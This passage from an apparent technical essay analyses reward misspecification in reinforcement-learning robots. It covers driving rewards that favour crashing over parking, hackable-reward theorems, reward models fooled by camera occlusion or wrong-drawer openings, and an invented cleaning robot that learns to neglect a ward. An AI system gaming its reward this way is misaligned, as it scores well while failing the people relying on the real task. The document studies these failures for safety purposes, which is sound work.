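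For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its journey with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven gave the crash the higher score, mostly because the reward for speed or distance over half a journey outweighed the collision penalty. One of the nine came from a racing game, where a crash matters less, and several of the estimates rest on guesses about route length or speed. However, the gaps between the scores are often too large for errors in those guesses to change which is higher. Under the CARLA reward, for example, the crash scores 501 and parking scores 0.

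Designing a reward by trial and error deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the result has been shown to work only with one learning algorithm, in one simulator, for about as long as the developers watched. The method does catch obvious failures, which is probably why Knox and colleagues found no car driving in circles. Knox and colleagues suspect that developers often train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and a robot that learns in service will certainly train for longer.

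The study shows that competent people can publish a reward function with a serious fault and not mention it. It examined research projects, so it does not show what any company uses on the road.

### The crash rate that a reward will accept

The third check is to calculate how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn more reward. For example, a 2018 system for crossing intersections loses 0.01 points per 0.2-second time step, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a left turn about 20 metres long that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds. They do not discount later rewards.

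- A successful crossing takes 20 steps, so it scores 1 − 0.20 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and scores −10 − 0.10 = −10.1.
- A car that never moves uses up all 100 steps and scores −1.

Let p be the probability of success at which driving and parking have the same expected score. Then

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The reward function favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. A car that crashed once in every ten crossings would average −0.29, comfortably better than −1 for staying put.

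Dividing 0.835 by 0.165 gives about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Adding half a crossing for the one that ended in the collision makes 5.56 crossings of 0.02 kilometres each, or about 0.11 kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could have crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 do, and still been approved.

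Applying the developers' discount factor of 0.99 at every step hardly helps, as the same calculation then gives about 0.14 kilometres per collision. The time limit also affects safety, even though it looks like a routine setting. The system allowed 60 seconds at intersections with a blocked view, which would lower the parked car's score to −3. Crossing would then score better than staying parked as long as fewer than roughly one crossing in three ended in a crash, so the time limit makes the car less safe where it can see least.

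A larger collision penalty would help, but it would have to rise from 10 to about 1,800 just to move the indifference point to one crash per thousand crossings, which is still terrible driving. Developers have reason to avoid so large a penalty because a beginner crashes all the time and may learn only to stand still. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. A machine already in service should be competent, so it doesn't need the smaller penalty. If its makers leave that penalty in place, the machine will keep learning under a reward they chose for a much worse driver.

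### When can a higher score never mean a worse job?

Sanity checks can find faults, but passing all eight does not show that a reward is safe to maximise. Skalse and colleagues asked what would. For two reward functions R₁ and R₂, let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π under each. The pair is *hackable*, in a given environment and for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

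J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from one policy to another can raise the score under the reward function that the engineers wrote, yet give a worse result under the objective they intended. If no such pair of policies exists, the written reward and the intended objective are *unhackable*. They can still differ, because one may score two policies equally while the other ranks one above the other. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot whose reward leaves out some of the rooms.

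Their first theorem applies to any set that includes some policy along with every sufficiently small variation on it. Two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies in such a set identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same score and so provides no training signal. The set of all policies meets this condition. So does the set of policies that score within a small margin of the best, so ignoring poor policies doesn't loosen this requirement.

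The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum over states and actions. Each term is the reward for taking an action in a state, multiplied by a count of how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. Plotted against these counts, the return is therefore a flat, tilted surface, and so is the intended objective. If the two surfaces tilt in even slightly different directions, some small change in the counts raises the return and lowers the intended objective.

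The result is different for a finite set of policies. The second theorem shows that if at least two policies in the set behave differently, then for any reward function there is another that differs from it usefully and is still unhackable. This is possible because a finite set may not include the policies that the two rewards would rank in opposite orders. A third theorem gives a procedure for deciding whether a reward has a *simplification*, a version that ranks some policies equally where the original did not, but never reverses their order.

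A maker choosing among five frozen policies can test all five for cleanliness and safety as well as score, and check whether any policy scores higher than another but does the job worse. But a robot that keeps learning in service by adjusting its action probabilities will try small variations on the tested policy. Unless its reward ranks policies just as the intended objective does, the theorem implies that some nearby policy scores higher and does the job worse, at least if the tested policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. Batch updates keep the number of installed policies finite, but that alone doesn't prevent the problem. The second theorem guarantees only that some unhackable reward exists, so the maker still has to compare each new policy with the old one on the real job.

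The result covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and it concerns what could happen. The learner might never find the bad policy, or the loss might be too small to matter. The definition also counts harmless reversals, such as a low score for an excellent policy that the learner will never find. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking. Even so, a robot maker cannot treat a rising reward, on its own, as evidence that the robot is still doing its job.

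### Rewards learned from people or written by a language model

When a reward function is hard to write, engineers can have the machine learn one. For example, they might collect people's judgements of a robot's attempts to fold a shirt and train a network, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements. The engineers then don't need a formula for a well-folded shirt, but the reward model can introduce a new fault by wrongly predicting what people would think.

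In a famous early example from 2017, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put itself between the camera and the object in a way that fooled the reward model. Skalse and colleagues also cite 2018 experiments on Atari games in which true performance collapsed while the learned reward kept rising.

More recent robot systems rely on people's judgements of whole attempts. In their 2025 laundry and espresso experiments, Amin and colleagues used a network that predicts how many steps remain. This network behaves somewhat like a potential. If the robot undoes its work, the predicted number of steps goes back up, so repeatedly doing and undoing the same work should not look like progress.

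The network can still score a bad result as good. If a box with a badly tucked flap looks finished, the network will rate the actions that produced it as fast progress. The person's verdict at the end can correct this, but only if they notice the flap. These robots got much better at their jobs, so learned evaluation can work. But in a fleet that updates as fast as AgiBot's did in 2026, the effects of a careless verdict could spread quickly.

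Using the learner's own value estimates as the potential for reward shaping has also had mixed results. In a 2025 study by Adamczyk and colleagues, cited by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

Engineers can also ask a language model to write the reward as code. The code tends to look sensible, but it may contain the kind of bonus that Ng and colleagues warned about. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards did not follow the potential-based form and could include extra terms, such as penalties for stagnation, so they were not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Bonuses given at every step are riskier because they can let the robot score more by delaying the finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids that problem, though it can still change which route scores best. If the reward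 comes from a vision model that scores camera images, the robot has some control over what those images show, as the grasping robot did.

Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to evaluate any learned reward without already knowing the objective it was meant to capture. Their checks still work on a reward of any origin. For example, a developer can use a learned reward to score a recording of a crash and a recording of a parked car, and see which scores higher. Skalse and colleagues call learned rewards "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before release. If a robot keeps training on a learned reward in service, its updated policy does not go through that validation.

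### Treating the reward as a clue

Another approach is to assume that the written reward will be wrong somewhere and have the robot work out where not to trust it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who trains a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths while keeping off the grass. Her test sites contain no lava, so her reward does not cover it. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it has no reason to go round.

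The method treats the written reward as evidence about what she wanted, and reads it together with the environment she wrote it for. It assumes that a designer is more likely to pick a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote and w for the weights that capture what she really wants, then

P(w̃ given w) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

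The number β sets how good a designer the robot assumes she is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w, given the w̃ she wrote. On her lava-free test sites, a reward that heavily penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the robot remains unsure about lava. To plan cautiously, it draws a sample of plausible rewards and chooses the route with the best worst-case score. It goes round the lava because the detour adds only a few steps, while driving through would be disastrous under some of the sampled rewards.

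The same reasoning helps when sensor readings are misleading. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training. Later the robot met cells that one sensor classified as the target and the other as grass. A robot that took its reward function literally could head for these false targets, but the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

In these grid worlds, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that maximised the stated reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each cell. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the known types, because the classifier could label lava as a target before planning began. The researchers assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the features they supplied, and that designers make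 simple, unsystematic mistakes. The inference involved solving planning problems in full, which takes a lot of computation outside a small grid.

A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the central assumption that the designer's reward produces nearly the best behaviour in the training environment. The method therefore suits faults that appear only in new surroundings. If the hospital cleaning robot's reward already favoured skipping slow wards during training, the robot would treat the skipping as evidence of what its makers wanted.

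Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their cautious robot also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. A cleaning robot built this way might stay out of a ward with an unfamiliar kind of bed because it could not rule out a terrible reward inside. The researchers expect the eventual solution to involve asking the designer, which would at least alert someone to the dirty ward.

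## How continued learning turns a reward fault into changed behaviour

A robot can work for months under a faulty reward function without doing anything wrong. The fault matters once the robot finds behaviour that earns more reward but does the job worse, and a robot that keeps learning has more chances to find it. This can happen because its surroundings change so that bad behaviour starts to earn more than good behaviour, or simply because the robot has had longer to search.

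### The robot that gives up on ward B

In this invented example, each hour the hospital cleaning robot either cleans ward B or skips it. Skipping scores 0. Cleaning earns 3 points for the dirt collected, but the robot loses 5 if it bumps into a bed or chair, which happens at most once per visit. The hospital agrees with the penalty for a bump but values a clean ward at 10 points, not 3. That difference is the reward fault.

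During validation, bumps occur on 20% of visits. Some time after release, staff move the furniture, and bumps occur on 80%.

| Average per hour | Bumps on 20% of visits | Bumps on 80% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for cleaning | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| True value of cleaning | 10 − 1 = +9 | 10 − 4 = +6 |
| Reward and true value of skipping | 0 | 0 |

In validation, the robot earns more reward by cleaning, which is also what the hospital wants, so it cleans and passes its tests. Not cleaning earns more only when the bump rate passes 60%, because the average reward for cleaning is zero at that rate (3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0). The hospital would still want the robot to clean. Even a test with bumps on half of all visits would not have revealed the fault.

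The robot keeps an estimate Q of what an hour's cleaning earns, and goes to the ward as long as Q is above zero. Each hour's choice stands alone here, so there are no later rewards to count, and the correction rule from the learning loop shortens to

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

where r is the latest reward and 0.1 is the learning rate. Q starts at 2. After the furniture moves, the average reward is −1, which is 3 below the estimate, and each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After n visits,

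expected Q = −1 + 3(0.9ⁿ)

This gives an expected estimate of +0.05 after 10 visits and −0.06 after 11. The robot stops going after the 11th visit because the estimate is then below zero.

The formula describes an average, but each visit earns either +3 or −2, so individual robots would stop visiting at different times. Seven bumps in a row are enough to push Q below zero, and about one robot in five would have a bump on each of its first seven visits.

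The average reward falls from +2 to −1 when the furniture moves, then climbs to 0 once the robot stays away, which looks like a dip and a recovery on a graph. Over the same period, the value to the hospital falls from 9 to 6, and then to 0.

A robot with a frozen policy would keep cleaning ward B and hitting the furniture on four visits out of five. By the hospital's values, that is worth 6 points an hour more than skipping the ward. If the robot were hitting patients, though, the true penalty for each bump might be more than 12.5 points, and then staying away would be right. So the example shows that the two robots fail differently, not that freezing is always safer. Staff will soon notice a robot that keeps crashing into beds, but may take much longer to notice one that has stopped coming.

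### Why the neglect lasts

The robot corrects Q only after a visit. Once it stops visiting, Q stays at −0.06 whatever happens in the ward.

Suppose the staff put the furniture back a week later. Cleaning would again earn +2 on average, and four visits in five would pass without a bump. One such visit would raise Q to about +0.25, enough for the robot to keep returning. But the robot wouldn't make that first visit, because Q would still be negative.

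Exploration can break the deadlock by sending the robot to a ward it would otherwise skip. If it does this in 5% of hours, the expected wait for a visit is 1/0.05 = 20 hours, and the chance of a full day without one is about 29%. The maker may have had a good reason to switch exploration off, since random actions near patients are risky, but the robot then never visits the ward and cannot discover that its estimate is out of date.

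Exploration does not correct the reward fault, and more of it would only make the robot's estimate of the faulty reward more accurate. While the furniture is in the way, each exploratory visit earns −1 on average and lowers Q further. If Q has fallen to about −1 by the time the staff restore the room, it takes four visits on average to bring the expected estimate back above zero. At one visit every 20 hours, that is more than three days. Until then, the ward gets about one cleaning a day instead of 24.

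A robot with a neural network may behave less predictably than this, because the same weights produce its estimates for every ward. Good experience in ward C could raise the estimate for ward B and end the neglect, but bad experience in ward B could also lower the estimates for other wards with similar beds, and the robot might then neglect those too.

The general problem is that a learning robot's actions determine its training data. Behdin and colleagues include this in their mathematical model of deployment, where the response to an action can depend on everything that has happened so far and the learner cannot count on returning to an earlier point. An engineer can put a simulated robot back at the door of ward B as often as necessary, but in a real hospital somebody first has to notice that the robot has stopped going in.

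### Cleaning robots that learn where dirt appears

Researchers working on cleaning robots have encountered versions of this problem. In 2005 Ahmadi and Stone described a robot that has to keep a building clean without knowing in advance where dirt tends to appear. For each small patch of floor, their method estimates the probability p that new dirt appears in one time step. If the robot last visited a patch t steps ago, it expects to find t × p pieces of dirt there, and it takes the route with the most expected dirt.

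This gives some protection against neglect, because the expected dirt in a patch grows while the robot stays away. In the invented example, Q changes only when the robot visits, but under Ahmadi and Stone's rule, the robot's incentive to visit ward B would grow every hour until it went back, unless its estimate of p had reached zero.

*Deep R-Learning for Continual Area Sweeping* (Shah, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) replaced this rule with reinforcement learning. The robot's reward depended on how many events, such as new messes, it detected per second. On a simulated 20-by-20 grid with five trouble spots, it did best when messes appeared at regular intervals and a cell could hold only one at a time. Under those conditions, it detected 43.7% more events per second than the older method and found each one 38.4% sooner on average.

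However, detecting more messes is a different goal from finding each one quickly. In another test, a simulated person wandered around making messes. Without the person's location, the learned policy detected messes at about seven times the rate of the older method, but took about eleven times as long on average to find one. When Shah and colleagues added the location to the robot's input, detection became 39.2% faster than under the older method. In a hospital, it matters how long a spill stays on the floor, but a robot rewarded for its detection rate can score well while leaving a few messes undiscovered for a very long time.

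The researchers also moved the robot to a random position every 50 steps, because otherwise it tended to explore near cells where events were frequent. This is easy in a simulator, but in a hospital someone would have to keep moving the robot to random wards. Although the task is continual, the robot learned in simulation and stopped learning when its performance no longer improved, after about 400,000 steps on average.

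A real robot has used a reward quite similar to the one in the invented example. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Dirt-Exploration for Cleaning-Auditing Robot* (Pathmakumar, Elara and colleagues, 2021) describes BELUGA, a robot that checks floors for dirt by pressing sticky tape onto them. It earned 1 point for finding dirt, gained 1 if the spot was new or lost 1 if it was not, and lost 10 for heading towards a likely collision. The policy was trained in four simulated rooms and then ran, without further learning, on the physical robot in a section of passage about 5 metres square.

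In two real trials, BELUGA correctly decided whether to take a sample at 73.7% and 80% of the places it visited, but it failed to explore all the dirty areas. Pathmakumar and colleagues say this was partly because it reached the maximum reward first, and partly because the dirt lay in different patterns from those in training. Each training attempt ended at 10 points, so the robot could earn no more reward by exploring the rest of the floor.

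Cameras elsewhere in the building can supply the missing evidence. *Optimal selective floor cleaning using deep learning algorithms and reconfigurable robot hTetro* (Ramalingam, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera network that tracked where people walked and detected stains and litter, so that a robot could be sent to clean only the dirty areas. In ward B, such a network would let staff see that the floor was dirty even if the robot never went there. This would solve only part of the problem, because the robot would still lose points on an average visit. Somebody would have to correct the reward function or order the robot to go.

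### When more training makes the result worse

Even if its environment stays the same, a learner may come across a policy that does the job worse but earns a higher reward. Skalse and colleagues' work on hackable rewards shows that such policies usually exist, but not whether a learner will find them.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in simulations of road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty reward functions. Some had bad weights, some used a poor stand-in for the goal, and some measured only part of the relevant area. They trained policies on the faulty rewards and scored them on the intended objective. To test more capable learners, they mainly enlarged the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control over actions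 and better observations.

Five of the nine faults led to worse results on the intended objective, and in four of those five the decline included a sudden change in behaviour. The clearest example involved cars joining a motorway. The intended objective was a short average journey time, but the reward used average speed. With a small network, the policy controlling one of the joining cars merged it into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. With a larger network, the policy stopped the car before the merge. This raised the average speed, because most of the traffic was already on the motorway and no longer had to slow down. It also raised the average journey time, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

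A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this. Checking whether the reward usually agrees with the intended objective would not have been enough either. In most of the simulations where reward hacking occurred, though not in the merging example, the reward and the objective rose and fell together across a policy's runs. Learning can still concentrate on the unusual cases where they disagree.

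For robots that learn in service, the most relevant experiment varied training time. In Riverraid, the objective was to keep the plane flying for as long as possible while moving smoothly, and the faulty reward gave too little weight to smoothness. Training at first improved both the reward and the true result, but further training raised the reward while making the true result worse. Some policies trained on a different Riverraid reward, which favoured staying alive without shooting, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. A short trial can easily end before the learner finds such a bug.

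Pan and colleagues trained all these policies in simulation, and none continued learning in deployment. The sudden changes in behaviour appeared between separate policies with networks of different sizes, rather than in one robot over time. A robot's network does not normally grow while the robot is in service, although a batch update could install a larger one. The Riverraid result is closer to continued learning in service, but it comes from one game.

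They also tested three detectors that looked for bad policies by comparing only the probabilities of their actions with those of a trusted policy. They judged each detector by how often it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 45.2% and 88.9% across five tasks, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. Two of them scored about 53% and 55% on the example of the stopped car, which may be obvious to someone watching the road.

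Fixing one bad behaviour can lead to another. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes simulated motorway driving in which a large reward for speed led to a policy that only accelerated, and the cars soon crashed. After the researchers lowered the speed reward, the cars learned to survive longer by changing lanes, but then got stuck changing lanes endlessly. The researchers therefore added a reward for driving in the right-hand lane.

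*PerlAD* (2026) also tested different combinations of reward terms for driving. The version that used only a distance reward scored poorly because it neglected critical driving constraints. The training used a form of simulation built from recorded data, so this too is evidence about training before release.

### Success and failure can rise together

A rising success rate does not rule out reward hacking, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of the robot's attempts. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, while the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%.

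For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting policy using the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened. Success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The reward model therefore caused most of the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

It could reward both behaviours because most of the robot's early failures, such as waving its arm around, achieved very little. Opening the right drawer scored 0.64 on average and opening the wrong one scored 0.61, both well above the average of 0.32 for all attempts.

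The mathematics assumes a common form of training that raises the reward while penalising large departures from the starting policy. The best policy under this arrangement gives an attempt τ the probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for changing. With a large β, the policy changes only slightly, and a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

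The reported figures imply an average score of about 0.18 for the other failures. If each attempt receives exactly the average score for its type, and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the probabilities of right-drawer, wrong-drawer and other attempts by 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43, before rescaling them to add up to 100%. Success rises from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, while other failures become less common. The measured rates after training were about 27% and 25%, fairly close to this rough estimate.

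Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. Given one randomly chosen success and one randomly chosen failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, that fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall test included so many easy failures that its result hid Robometer's low accuracy on the difficult ones.

Luo and colleagues also tested this explanation by making predictions before training, which gives better evidence than explaining the results afterwards. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube while ignoring a decoy. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from one position. The researchers predicted that training would make the arm choose the decoy more often when the decoy was in that position, and the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, where they predicted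 no such increase, wrong stacks disappeared.

They then ran the drawer policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 trials for each reward and for the starting policy. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, policies trained on the simulator's record in 10.0%, and policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%. The difference between the two trained groups is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 25, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The policies trained with Robometer also succeeded more often than the starting policy, in 17.5% of trials compared with 10.8%.

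The physical robot ran frozen policies, so this was not online learning either. In simulation, however, wrong-drawer failures increased as further training moved the policy away from its starting point. In a separate experiment with a more restricted learner, stronger optimisation made wrong-drawer attempts so common that the success rate began to fall. A maker who stopped monitoring the success rate while it was still rising could miss that later decline.

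More encouragingly, *RoboReward* (2026) reports that reward models with better accuracy on recorded attempts also produced better results in reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots. It also warns that small reward mistakes can affect how well a policy improves. Luo and colleagues' work doesn't contradict this, but it shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. When they trained the drawer policy using the RoboReward model, success and wrong-drawer failures again rose together.

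*Robometer* (2026), which introduced the other reward model, describes an experiment in which a policy learned online over 10,000 steps. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot handled an object other than the target bowl. Robometer correctly identified 18 successes and accepted no failures as successes. A reward model's accuracy on one task may not carry over to another, however. On Luo and colleagues' drawer task, the same success threshold accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes.

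Luo and colleagues found a remedy that works in simulation. After each attempt, they put every object not named in the instruction back where it started, then made new images and scored those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward, and training no longer made it noticeably more common. Resetting objects is harder in a real ward, where they include other people's belongings.

### Forgetting how to behave safely

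Learning can also damage behaviour the robot has already learned. A neural network uses many of the same weights in different situations, so a change that improves its actions in one can worsen them in another. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier ability *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a cleaning robot that spends a month in empty corridors might become faster there but stop slowing down near people. If its reward doesn't penalise passing people too fast, it has no incentive to relearn the habit.

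In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots forget safety constraints as their circumstances change. They used three simulated machines that kept learning throughout. A two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot had to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit, while their legs disappeared and returned every million time steps. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug, and its task changed every 2 million steps.

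The researchers compared eight learning algorithms, running each five times with different random seeds, although one ran out of memory on the two larger problems. Five of the eight show the main pattern. The runner's cost is the number of time steps it spends above the speed limit, and the arm's cost is the mug's cumulative tilt in degrees.

| Algorithm | Approach | Runner: reward | Runner: safety cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: safety cost |
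|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises reward only | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | Limits the safety cost | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | Adjusts a safety penalty as it learns | 1,488 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | Protects weights that mattered earlier | 2,037 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | Protects weights and penalises unsafe actions | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

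EWC stands for *elastic weight consolidation*. After each task, it records the network's weights and estimates how much each one affected the choice of actions. During later learning, it adds the penalty

Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a current weight, θᵢ* is its recorded value, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the overall strength. The network can change unimportant weights cheaply, but pays more for changing important ones. This protects what the robot used to do, whether or not that was safe. In the table, PPO+EWC has almost as many speed violations as plain PPO. Safe EWC does much better because it also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

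Under CPO, mug-tipping rose sharply when the arm switched from closing the tap to pushing the button, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. It rose again when the arm later returned to the button. The first increase might only show that the arm had not yet learned to avoid the mug while pushing the button. The second increase is stronger evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practised that job.

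Safe EWC avoided these sharp increases, but the arm completed its jobs only 14% of the time. CPPO-PID had the lowest safety cost of all, but its success rate was 1%. An arm that does hardly anything useful is unlikely to knock much over. The cleaner in ward B also avoided collisions by doing little useful work, so a safety filter that checks for dangerous movements may detect nothing wrong.

The arm's safety costs varied widely between runs and tasks. PPO's average was 112,210 with a standard deviation of 245,724, so the ranking of algorithms on that measure is not very reliable. The runner's results are clearer. The four algorithms that limited or penalised the safety cost had average costs between 393 and 831, while PPO, PPO+EWC and another version of EWC that used the safety cost only to decide which weights to protect all had costs above 6,000.

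In a further test, Coursey and colleagues moved the safety penalty from the reward to the loss, which is calculated later in training, and the runner's safety cost rose from 393 to 6,423. Every reported figure, including the spread between runs, exactly matches the version with no safety penalty. The penalty was still in the code but probably had no effect, whereas they suggest it was too weak. A cost recorded from past behaviour is a fixed number by the time the algorithm calculates the loss, and adding a fixed number does not change how the algorithm adjusts the weights.

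This study comes closer to continual online learning than the experiments by Pan's and Luo's teams because its machines had to adapt without a break between training and use. However, it took place entirely in simulation. The algorithms were also given a signal when a task changed, whereas a hospital robot usually gets no signal when someone moves the beds. The safety limits applied on average, so individual violations were allowed, but even one serious collision with a patient is unacceptable.

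Forgetting could make the robot's neglect of ward B harder to reverse. While the robot stays away, it gets no practice at steering between closely spaced beds, and learning elsewhere may weaken that skill. When it returns to the ward to explore, it may bump into more things than it did in validation, even if the staff have returned every bed to its original place. The poor score from that visit would make it even less likely to go back.

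## Why earlier test results stop applying

A cleaning robot that is out of practice at steering between beds may hit more of them than it did in validation. The test results were accurate at the time, but they describe a policy the robot no longer runs. How well they predict the new policy's behaviour depends on how much it differs from the old one, but even a tiny difference can remove most of the original guarantee.

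### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Suppose the maker tests one fixed policy in 3,000 independent ten-minute runs, and the robot never hits anyone. If the policy's true probability of failure is p per run, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 0.0497. A policy that fails more than once in 1,000 runs would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing. Engineers mean this when they say the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

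The 95% figure describes how unlikely a bad policy would be to pass the test, not how likely this policy is to be safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the probability of being safe also depends on how likely a low failure rate seemed before the test.

The result holds only if the runs resemble real use and the failure rate stays the same from run to run. The maker must also count the right failures, since 3,000 runs that record only collisions provide no evidence about skipped wards. Finally, all 3,000 runs must use the same policy, a condition that continued learning breaks.

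### How much carries over to a changed policy

Bragg and Habli outline a safety case for a reinforcement learner that includes a claim of "safe reconfiguration", meaning that the system can change its behaviour without introducing a new hazard. They leave the evidence for that claim to later work. A maker might try to provide that evidence by showing that each update changes the policy only slightly.

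One measure of how much the policy has changed in a state is the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities. If the old policy turned left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the new one turns left 69% of the time and right 31%, the total variation is 0.01. Let d be the largest total variation in any state.

Suppose both policies run from the same starting point, with the same people walking past at the same moments. A proof in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that the two random choices can be linked so that the policies pick the same action with probability at least 1 − d. As long as they have agreed so far, both robots are in the same state, so the same bound applies to their next choice. The chance that they agree on all H decisions in a run is therefore at least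 (1 − d)ᴴ. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) uses a similar product for tasks of fixed length, with a separate limit on the change at each step.

If the two policies agree throughout, the new one fails only when the old one does, which has probability at most p. If they disagree anywhere, the old tests no longer show what happens, so the calculation has to assume a failure. This gives

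new failure probability ≤ p + 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ

A ten-minute run has 600 decisions at one decision per second and 6,000 at ten per second. With p = 0.001, the bound is as follows.

| Largest change in any state (d) | Bound for 600 decisions | Bound for 6,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.059 | 0.45 |
| 0.00001 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| 0.0000017 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

If the new policy chooses differently from the tested one in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 45%. To keep that limit at 0.2%, the two policies can differ in only about 1 of every 600,000 decisions.

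The 45% figure describes how much the safety guarantee weakens. It does not predict that the robot will fail. The different actions may be harmless or even make the robot safer, for example by slowing it down near people. But the maker cannot get a much better bound from the old tests alone. If a new policy copied the old one but drove at the nearest person once in every 1,000 decisions, it would fail in about 45% of its ten-minute runs, and the old test record would be the same.

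Total variation can exaggerate small changes in behaviour because it ignores how similar two actions are. Suppose the policy picks its steering angle at random from a bell curve. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) measures the change in such a policy by how much the old and new curves overlap. Moving the curve sideways by a hundredth of its standard deviation gives d = 0.004, which raises the bound for 600 decisions to 0.91, even though nobody watching would notice the change. If the policy has no randomness, any change to its action in a state gives d = 1 in that state. An engineer can do better by showing that small steering differences lead to small differences in the robot's path, but this requires a model of how the robot moves and evidence that the model is right.

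Small updates also add up. If the robot learns every night and each update stays within 0.0000017, a year of updates could bring the total change to about 0.0006 and the bound to about 0.31. The maker therefore has to compare each new policy with the one it tested, because a comparison with the previous night's policy would miss the accumulated change.

### Different places in the same building

A changed policy also takes the robot to different places. Suppose the cleaner's route passes a lift lobby with a glass wall that confuses its sensors. Under the tested policy, the robot enters the lobby once in 1,000 runs and hits something on one visit in ten. That is one collision there per 10,000 runs, so 3,000 test runs would have a 74% chance of including none.

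An update then makes the robot enter the lobby on half of its runs, because the floor there is large and easy to clean. It now hits something in 5% of runs, 500 times as often as before. The update changed only the robot's choice at the junction outside the lobby. The lobby itself is unchanged and was always within the operational design domain, and the robot drives inside it as before. During the tests, the robot entered the lobby about three times, which was enough when it hardly ever went there.

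Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle had a similar weakness. It passed its random trials but failed those that began close to the obstacle. An update that made it pass nearer to the obstacle could worsen its average results, even if it handled each situation as well as before, because it would be in the difficult situations more often.

*FERPO* (2026), which presents a training algorithm, derives a limit on how far the robot's visits can shift. Let D be the total variation between the states that the old and new policies visit, with later visits counting for less. Part of the difference at each step carries over from the step before, and part comes from newly changed actions, so

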